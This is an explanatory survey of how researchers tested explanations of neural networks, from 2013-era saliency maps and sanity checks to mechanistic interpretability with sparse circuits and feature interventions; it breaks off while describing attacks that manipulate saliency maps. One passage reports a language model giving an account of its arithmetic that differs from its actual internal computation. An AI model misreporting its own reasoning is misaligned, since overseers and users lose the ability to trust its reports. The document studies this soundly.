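# How standards of evidence for explaining neural networks changed, from saliency maps to mechanistic interpretability

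## What it means to test an explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into a guess about what it shows. Its developers design the training process, but nobody writes the steps the finished network follows to turn input into output. Training sets the thousands or billions of numbers that determine those steps, and a person can learn very little by reading the numbers.

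Since about 2013, researchers have tried to work out, after the fact, the steps a network takes. Much of the early work belongs to explainable AI (XAI), a field in which researchers produce human-readable reasons for a model's outputs, often by scoring parts of the input. In a later line of work, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, the older work aimed to explain why a model made one particular decision, while the newer work aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems.

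An explanation of a neural network is a claim about the network, and a false claim can look as convincing as a true one. The kind of evidence researchers accept for an explanation has changed several times since 2013.

### Two small networks

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics education website, describes a network that sorts images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The network's first layer holds one number per pixel, its brightness from 0 to 1. Two hidden layers of 16 numbers each follow, then an output layer of ten numbers, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit with the largest number. Each unit that holds a number is called a neuron, and its number for a given image is its activation.

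A neuron gets its activation from the layer before. If that layer's activations are a₁ to aₙ, the neuron's own activation is

σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The w's are weights, one for each incoming connection. The bias b sets how large the sum must be before the neuron becomes active, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 numbers in all. Training adjusts these numbers, and they stay fixed afterwards while the activations change with every image.

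A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. MLP layers consist of neurons and process each token position separately, while attention layers move information between positions.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models, so that a person could follow the few remaining connections. One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, as Python requires.

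The model matches the closing quotation mark to the opening one in two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on both single and double opening marks, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Several layers later, an attention head (one unit of an attention layer) uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark. Dense models, which use most of their weights, can rarely be separated into such clear parts. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation for comparable ability, so they are useful for study but not as replacements for dense models.

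### Four forms of explanation

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it matters to the model's output. For an image of a 7, the map might colour the top bar brightly and leave the background dark. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such a map as a claim that some parts of the input are more relevant to the decision than others. They note that people who use maps this way also assume that the parts contribute independently. But a bar across the top of a digit counts towards a 7 or a 5 depending on what lies below it, and one score per pixel cannot express that dependence. The map also does not describe what the network does with the pixels it highlights.

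A label for a neuron, such as "quote detector", is a claim about when the neuron is active. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer a description that also covers the neuron's downstream effects. Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Gao and colleagues found that even in their sparse models, only some of the parts they had labelled kept a single meaning across all the training data.

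A circuit is a subgraph of the network (a set of components and the connections between them) proposed to carry out a particular behaviour. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Anyone who proposes a circuit is claiming that its parts are enough to produce the behaviour and that the behaviour depends on them.

The fourth form treats the 16 activations in a hidden layer of the digit classifier as the coordinates of a point in a 16-dimensional space. A direction v in that space is a fixed set of proportions across the 16 neurons, and the sum v₁a₁ + … + v₁₆a₁₆ measures how strongly the current activations point that way. Researchers call a property of the input a feature if they think the network represents it, whether with one neuron or with a direction. They turned to directions largely because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks overlap features to store more of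 them than they have neurons. If the hypothesis is right, we should expect polysemantic neurons. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to search for very large numbers of such directions at once.

Someone who names a feature direction usually claims that it tracks a property and that the network uses it. Gao and colleagues tested the second claim on an ordinary dense model that they had coupled to a sparse one. They translated a change in the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type into a change in the dense model's activations, and applied it while the dense model was reading a double-quoted string. The probability that the model would close the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

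### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's plausibility is how correct it looks to a person, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that many researchers conflated the two, often without naming either.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, its reply described the method children learn at school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is valid, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, somewhere near 92. A second path used only the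 last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The two paths combined to give 95. The same parts of the model were active in the longer exchange, where it went on to describe carrying the 1.

They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, and having learned to add separately. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) extends the point to any explanation a model gives of itself. The model computes the explanation after it has given the answer, and nothing guarantees that this second computation uses whatever caused the answer. Reading more transcripts won't show whether it did, because when an explanation leaves out a cause, the text would be the same whether the second computation ignored that cause or used it without naming it.

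The two-path account is also an explanation, so it needs testing too. Lindsey and colleagues traced it in a replacement model, a more readable but imperfect imitation of Claude, and they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also have some evidence from the original model. In a list of academic citations, the feature for "6 plus 9" helped predict a year of publication. When they swapped it for a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so its last digit matched the new sum.

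Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of the reasons, may be worse off than a judge who sees no account. They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. That degree is still hard to measure. Researchers rely on indirect measures that make different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem because the results vary across tasks and models.

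### Five kinds of evidence

A test provides little evidence for an explanation unless the explanation could have failed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this condition independence. Five kinds of evidence recur in arguments about explanations, and they meet this condition to very different degrees.

The weakest test is whether the explanation looks right to a person. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, summed up the standard of their day as "you'll know it when you see it", and thought it acceptable only as a first test. 3Blue1Brown begins with the appealing hope that the digit classifier's first hidden layer picks out short edges and the second assembles them into loops and lines. But when 3Blue1Brown examines the trained network in *Analyzing our neural network*, the weights into the first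 hidden layer look almost random. The network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, yet it confidently labels an image of pure noise as a 5. Inspection can show that people understand an explanation, and it sometimes exposes a bad one, but it cannot show that the network works as described.

A harder test is to give a person or another model the explanation and a new input, and have them predict the neuron's activation or the model's output. Some explanations make the output trivial to guess because they reveal it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gives the example of LIME, a method for explaining single decisions that displays a predicted probability along with its reasons.

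Gao and colleagues made a riskier prediction about another of their circuits, which determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The average shrinks as the text grows, so they expected the model to close a long nested list with one bracket too few. The intact network made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction shows that an explanation captures a regularity beyond the examples that suggested it, but it cannot by itself show that the part named in the explanation causes the output.

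The third kind of evidence comes from changing the model and checking whether the explanation changes. If all 13,002 numbers in the digit classifier are replaced with random ones, the network can no longer tell a 7 from a 2. If a heatmap method still traces the 7, the tracing comes from the picture rather than from anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every analysis on both the trained network and a randomized copy. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A method fails the test if it gives the same explanation for both networks. Different explanations show only that the method's output depends on the weights, which it may still describe wrongly.

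To test an explanation by intervention, researchers change the part of the network it names and see whether the output changes as predicted. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or a value resampled from another input. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside their circuits at its average, and the models still did the tasks. When they instead ablated the circuits and left the rest alone, performance collapsed. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run.

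Replacing features can be more informative than removing them. Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin" when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusals to illustrate the limits of such results. If certain activations predict when a model will refuse a request, this shows only that an observer can read refusal from them. If changing the activations changes the refusals, they have an effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new kind of attack. Failed interventions are also ambiguous, because networks often contain several pathways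 that can each produce the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing. Even an intervention that changes the output on the inputs tested cannot show that the proposed explanation is the only one that fits.

Finally, an explanation may help someone do a task better than a simpler method would. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this strong evidence when real people are doing a real task, such as doctors using explanations while making diagnoses. Sharkey and colleagues add that the method must be compared with good alternatives on tasks that weren't chosen to favor it, and they found such comparisons uncommon.

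If an explanation helps people do a task better, that shows it is useful for the task, but not that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the maps reflected how the model reached its answers.

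### The periods from 2013 to 2026

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim described a field in which researchers relied on recognizing a good explanation when they saw one. By May 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* was using falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability as standards for methods. The periods between these dates overlap because older methods stayed in use as newer ones arrived.

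| Period | What researchers explained networks with | Where they looked for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Saliency maps, mostly for image classifiers | Inspection by eye |
| 2017–2020 | Saliency maps | Sanity checks, minimal tests that any valid method should pass |
| 2018–2021 | Attention weights, labels for single neurons, and probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) | Counterexamples and control experiments |
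| 2020–2021 | Circuits in image classifiers, published in the online journal *Distill* | Several lines of evidence for one claim |
| 2020–2023 | Circuits in language models | Ablation and activation patching |
| 2023–2026 | Features from sparse autoencoders, often with descriptions written by language models | Prediction scores, random baselines, benchmarks with known answers |
| 2024–2026 | All of these | Statistical tests, explicit causal claims, and preregistration (fixing hypotheses and thresholds before seeing results) |

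## 2013 to 2017: saliency maps judged by eye

Convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, began to set records in image recognition in 2012, and saliency maps spread soon after. Most of the networks in this section learned from ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers published a series of methods for mapping which pixels such a network relies on, and they judged the maps mainly by eye.

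### Computing a map

In a linear classifier, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. Close to one particular image x, a deep network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient, the rate at which the class score S changes as each pixel changes. Their map is the size of the gradient:

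M(pixel) = |∂S/∂x(pixel)|

For a colour image they took the largest value across the three colour channels.

The gradient describes tiny changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made a large one: they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability f of the correct class at each position p. The importance of a position is the drop in that probability:

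M(p) = f(x) − f(x with a grey square at p)

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many patches at once. The program divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and records the classifier's output f(z) for each altered image z. It then looks for a simple linear model g that predicts those outputs from z′, a list of which patches are still visible. The best g minimizes

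Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where π(z) is larger for altered images that are closer to the original. A cap on the number of patches in g keeps the explanation short, and the weights of g are the explanation.

Zeiler and Fergus also used deconvolution, which runs the network's operations in reverse, from one activation back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as computing a gradient. The two differ only at the ReLU, the function that these networks use in place of the sigmoid and that turns negative numbers into zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. If a is the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and R is the signal that reaches it on the way back, the three methods differ as follows:

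| Method | Signal passed further back |
|---|---|
| Gradient | R if a > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if a > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

Guided backpropagation drops every signal that would lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops at the last convolutional layer, where each filter k produces a coarse grid of activations Aᵏ, 14 × 14 in some networks. The method averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

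αₖ = average over positions (i, j) of ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

M = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Multiplying this blurry map by a guided backpropagation map gives a detailed one, Guided Grad-CAM.

A gradient can be zero even where an input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, though moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients of the network's output F along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, usually a black image, to the actual image:

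IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the score for x is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in F. The pixels' scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Gradients also fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, which makes the maps speckled. SmoothGrad, by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

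M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + random noise)

### The evidence in the original papers

All of these papers showed pictures, and for some of the methods the pictures were nearly all the evidence. Zeiler and Fergus demonstrated occlusion on three test images. When the grey square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the classifier's answer became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model was clearly locating objects and not just using the surroundings, but three images are little evidence for such a broad claim. They also used occlusion to check their deconvolution pictures, and found that hiding the pictured region reduced the filter's activity. But in two of the three images, the most active filter was a poor guide to the classifier's decision. On a photograph of a car, that filter responded to lettering, while the classifier depended most on a wheel.

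Springenberg and colleagues supported guided backpropagation by comparing its pictures with those of older methods on a handful of images and pointing out that its pictures were sharper and cleaner. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME's use on image networks with a single photograph. The network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which they considered a reasonable explanation for the mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues showed a selection of images on which integrated gradients seemed to pick out distinctive features better than gradients multiplied by the image. Smilkov and colleagues were more careful and inspected a random sample of 200 images, but they also chose the amount of noise by judging which maps looked best.

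Some papers measured how well a map overlaps the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localization contest with boxes drawn from their gradient maps. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained without labels for objects' positions. The maps clearly held some information about where objects were. The score somewhat overstates how much, because a separate program used the photograph's colours to grow the brightest spots into a whole object before drawing the box. Selvaraju and colleagues later reported an error rate of 56.5% for Grad-CAM with one guess per image, against 61.1% for gradient maps of the same network.

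They also showed 43 crowdworkers maps made for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object the map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53% with deconvolution and 44% with guided backpropagation. People were therefore worse at identifying the class from guided backpropagation than from deconvolution, although Selvaraju and colleagues thought guided backpropagation more attractive. To test faithfulness, they compared the maps with occlusion maps over 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They described Grad-CAM as more faithful than all existing methods. That may be true, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak, and occlusion maps have flaws of their own.

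Ribeiro and colleagues went further by testing LIME on classifiers whose important cues they already knew. They trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They also built a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies from 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from a second look. The study is still good evidence that a map can expose a major fault, at least in a simple classifier that relies mainly on one cue.

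### What a good-looking map can hide

Researchers had sensible reasons to rely on inspection. Nobody had a correct map to compare with, as Smilkov and colleagues pointed out, and maps sometimes led to the discovery of real problems. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the images, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%.

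But a map can also look right because it copies the image. Several methods multiply their scores by the pixel values, and Smilkov and colleagues warned that an edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the map even if the underlying scores contain none. The multiplication also hides any pixel coded as zero, so if black is zero, a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Smilkov and colleagues also found that a map could come out almost entirely black unless they capped the few most extreme values before displaying it. An observer who prefers a crisper map may therefore be responding to the photograph or the colour scale. Researchers tested this suspicion from 2017 onwards by shifting inputs and randomizing weights.

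The other confusion comes from the viewer's expectations. Smilkov and colleagues counted a map as coherent when it highlighted only the object. By that standard, the correct map for the husky classifier would be bad, because it would highlight snow. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already objected that a heatmap does not have to match human intuition or the object's outline. Their example was a handwritten 3. A map that neatly covers the whole digit looks excellent but does not explain why the classifier did not answer 8 or 9, since the evidence against those digits is the empty space on the left, where a stroke is missing.

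An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that a saliency map can look right when the classifier's answer is wrong. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the correct animals. Selvaraju and colleagues presented this as robustness, but it also means that the maps would not have alerted a viewer to the network's mistake.

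### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Samek and colleagues believed they were the first to ask how to judge heatmaps objectively. Their test, now often called pixel flipping, starts from a simple prediction: if a map ranks the regions of an image correctly, then destroying the top-ranked ones should quickly ruin the classifier's score. They divided each image into 9 × 9 blocks of pixels and replaced the blocks with random colours, beginning with the one that the map ranked highest. After 100 blocks they had replaced about 16% of the image. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements and L for the total number, the result is the average drop in the score:

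AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], averaged over all images

They ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and compared every method with a baseline that destroyed blocks in random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three collections. This method, from the same group, passes the output score backwards through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer. Deconvolution came second. Gradient maps came last, and on one collection, SUN397, they did worse than random order, which an observer might not have guessed from the maps alone, even if they looked noisy.

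Samek and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that the classifier had learned from a different collection of scenes, so its gradients on SUN397 were less reliable. The second was that a gradient shows which small changes would make an image look more or less like a car, not which parts of the image already count as evidence for a car. On the second explanation, the gradient maps were not wrong, but people misread them as showing that evidence.

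Sundararajan and colleagues had a more basic objection. A photograph with blocks of random colour is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange, not because the blocks covered the evidence. The random baseline helps because it does the same amount of damage, but damage concentrated on one object might confuse a network more than damage scattered over the scene. They also rejected overlap with hand-drawn boxes as a test, because the background can be real evidence, such as the leaf under a butterfly in one of their images. In every test they could think of, a bad result might come from the altered data, the model or the explanation method, and they saw no way to tell which.

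They therefore tried to justify integrated gradients by axioms, requirements that any reasonable method should meet. One is that an input must get a non-zero score if changing it alone changes the output, which plain gradients fail in the example above. Another is that two networks with identical outputs for every input must get identical explanations. These axioms still leave a choice of methods. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while a rival method based on Shapley values, from the economics of sharing costs, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to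 the original claims that the method was unique, and supplies four new sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. Even a watertight proof of this kind is only about the formula and cannot show that a person who looks at the map will learn how the network decides.

### Two papers on the missing standard

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the problem began with the word "interpretable", which researchers regularly applied to their models without defining it. Lipton's reading of the literature suggested that the term had no settled meaning, which gave claims of interpretability a "quasi-scientific character". Some researchers wanted transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works. Others wanted explanations after the fact, which may be useful without describing the mechanism. Lipton put saliency maps in the second group.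 The distinction matters for evidence, because showing that a map helps a doctor requires a different test from showing that it describes the model's computation. Lipton also noted that proposed European rules would give people a right to an explanation, while nobody knew how to prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing".

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation to replace judging explanations by eye. The most demanding has real people do a real task, the next has people do a simplified task, and the least demanding uses a numerical proxy and no people. They thought the least demanding level was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that kind of explanation. Few saliency methods had that validation, and even the upper two levels measure how much an explanation helps people rather than how faithful it is to the network.

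### How common the habit was, and is

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 review, said a major limitation of visualization methods was that the people who developed a method typically judged its pictures themselves. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that had introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in five tested the explanations with users.

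Scientists who use these methods have continued to judge explanations by eye despite the criticism. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025, using a language model to extract the details and checking 100 papers by hand. They found that 86% of the studies used a single explanation method, and nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate it. Only 2.81% ran laboratory experiments to check what the explanations suggested. Most papers reported one to three successes, usually without mentioning whether the researchers had looked at other cases.

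Zhou and colleagues then tested what this habit can conceal. They used three models that predict where transcription factors, proteins that help control genes, will bind to DNA. For many of the sequences, earlier experiments had located the binding site, so they could check the explanations against it. They applied five methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, to the same predictions. Even the two methods that agreed best had an average rank correlation of only 0.373. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding pattern, all five methods usually found much of the site in one of the models. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, they almost never did, though Zhou and colleagues note that individual successes were still easy to find and print.

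The SP1 and TBP results do not show that the methods misdescribed the model. These two proteins bind in regions with an unusual overall mix of DNA letters, and a model could predict binding from the mix alone. When Zhou and colleagues ran a version of pixel flipping on the same model, masking the top-ranked letters first, its predictions for SP1 and TBP hardly fell, whichever method ranked the letters. That would happen if the evidence were spread along the whole sequence, with no short decisive stretch to find, or if all five methods had missed such a stretch.

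## 2017 to 2020: the tests that saliency maps failed

From late 2017, researchers began testing saliency methods by changing one thing and predicting what should happen to the map. The map should stay the same after a change that leaves the network's behaviour alone, but differ after one that destroys what the network has learned. Several popular methods failed one kind of test or the other.

### Shifting the input

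Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that differ only in how they encode the input. A small linear model shows the idea. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (2, −1), b = 0 and x = (1, 3):

f(x) = 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 + 0 = −1

Now add 1 to both inputs, which gives x = (2, 4), and lower b to −1 to compensate:

f(x) = 2 × 2 − 1 × 4 − 1 = −1

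The output is the same, as it would be for any other input shifted this way. The gradient is (2, −1) in both cases. But gradient times input, a common way to score pixels, changes from (2, −3) to (4, −4). The first pixel's score doubles, although the two models treat the data identically.

Kindermans and colleagues repeated this with a network that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection with 98.3% accuracy. One version of the network took pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other took pixels coded from −1 to 0, and the researchers adjusted the biases so that the outputs matched. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for both versions, while gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients produced the same map when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, which moved with the shift, but a different map when the baseline was zero.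 When the researchers shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the maps with either baseline.

Part of this failure comes from the user's choice of baseline. In the second encoding, zero means white, so a zero baseline compares the digit with a white image instead of a black one. The two comparisons can reasonably give different maps. The danger is that a reader may not know which comparison the map shows. A method can also pass this test and still be bad. Guided backpropagation passed it, then failed a more basic test.

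### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimal test, which was to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. In the cascading version, they randomized the output layer, then the next layer down as well, and so on to the input, recomputing the map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, and ran the checks on smaller networks trained on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing.

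They compared each new map with the original using four measures. Two were rank correlations of the pixel scores, one that kept the plus and minus signs and one that ignored them. The third, SSIM, compares local structure in two images, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four were close to zero for pairs of unrelated random maps.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the researchers randomized the network's weights, so those methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies by them, showed no change however much of the network was randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The correlation between their original and new maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if it included the signs, but stayed high if it used absolute values. The bird in one photograph was still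 recognizable after several more steps of randomization. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the user looks at the signs, which the original gradient maps of 2013 had discarded.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. On new images, such a network can do no better than guess. Gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape clearly. An analyst could easily have mistaken the last two methods' maps for those of a working classifier.

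The shape survives in integrated gradients and gradient times input because both methods multiply by the pixel values, a problem Smilkov and colleagues had pointed out. Edges can also appear without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. That pattern stays the same across a plain region and changes at an edge, and so does the gradient, so even an untrained filter can trace outlines. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

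One detail of the guided backpropagation result was wrong because of a bug in the earlier code, which *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed. The bug kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random, but the maps do depend on those layers. It may also have affected the most alarming example, a pair of almost indistinguishable maps of a child's X-ray, one from a trained network and one from a fully random network. Sixt and colleagues still found that randomizing the last layer, which produces the network's output, did not change the maps.

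### Why later layers drop out of the map

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a small network with random weights. Call a patch of the image y, a random filter w, and the random weight from that filter to the class score V. The method draws the patch as

Σ over filters of ReLU(V) × w × [1 if w·y > 0, otherwise 0]

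The last factor keeps only the filters that responded to the patch y. Random filters point in every direction, but those that respond to y all point partly towards it, so their average resembles y. ReLU(V) is never negative, so the filters reinforce one another. Together, the patches reproduce the photograph, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. A plain gradient uses V instead of ReLU(V), and since V is negative as often as positive, the sum is noise.

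Trained filters respond to edges and ignore blank regions, so in a trained network the redrawn photograph becomes a clean outline. Nie and colleagues tested this account on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Across 10,000 photographs, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than guided backpropagation or deconvolution maps for the same classes. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda that caused the network to label it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

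Sixt and colleagues found a similar fault, with a different cause, in several other methods that modify backpropagation. These include versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that had done best in pixel flipping. In those versions, each layer passes relevance back to the layer below through a matrix that contains no negative numbers. Suppose that every layer has two units, and that each unit passes two-thirds of its relevance to one unit below and one-third to the other. The map for "cat" starts with all the relevance on one output, and the map for "dog" with all of it on the other:

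| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

After three layers, the two maps are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The choice of class can then change only the overall scale of the map, and normalizing the map for display removes that scale.

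They measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs. For the affected methods, the map for the correct class was nearly identical to the map for a random class, with a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. One modified method, DeepLIFT, avoided the problem because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they are propagated backward. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too, as the theory predicts.

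Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed partly because standard test images usually contain objects of only one class. If a photograph contains only a dog, a map that ignores the class will still highlight the dog. This may also help explain why such methods did well in pixel flipping, since destroying the only object lowers the network's score whether or not the map reflects its decision.

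### Changing the map but not the prediction

Unlike guided backpropagation, whose maps changed too little, other methods produce maps that change too much. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for alterations, invisible to a person, that moved the highlighted region without changing the predicted class. In a photograph of a truck, they moved it from the truck to a cloud. Across 512 ImageNet photographs, even random noise of the same size left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000, and the deliberate attacks changed the maps far more.

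If δ is a small change to the image, the gradient of the class score S changes by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the score curves. An image has many thousands of pixels, so changes that are tiny in each one can add up to a large change in the gradient if an attacker chooses them to work together.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went on to choose the new map themselves. If h(x) is the map, g(x) the network's output and hᵗ the desired map, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimizes

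‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

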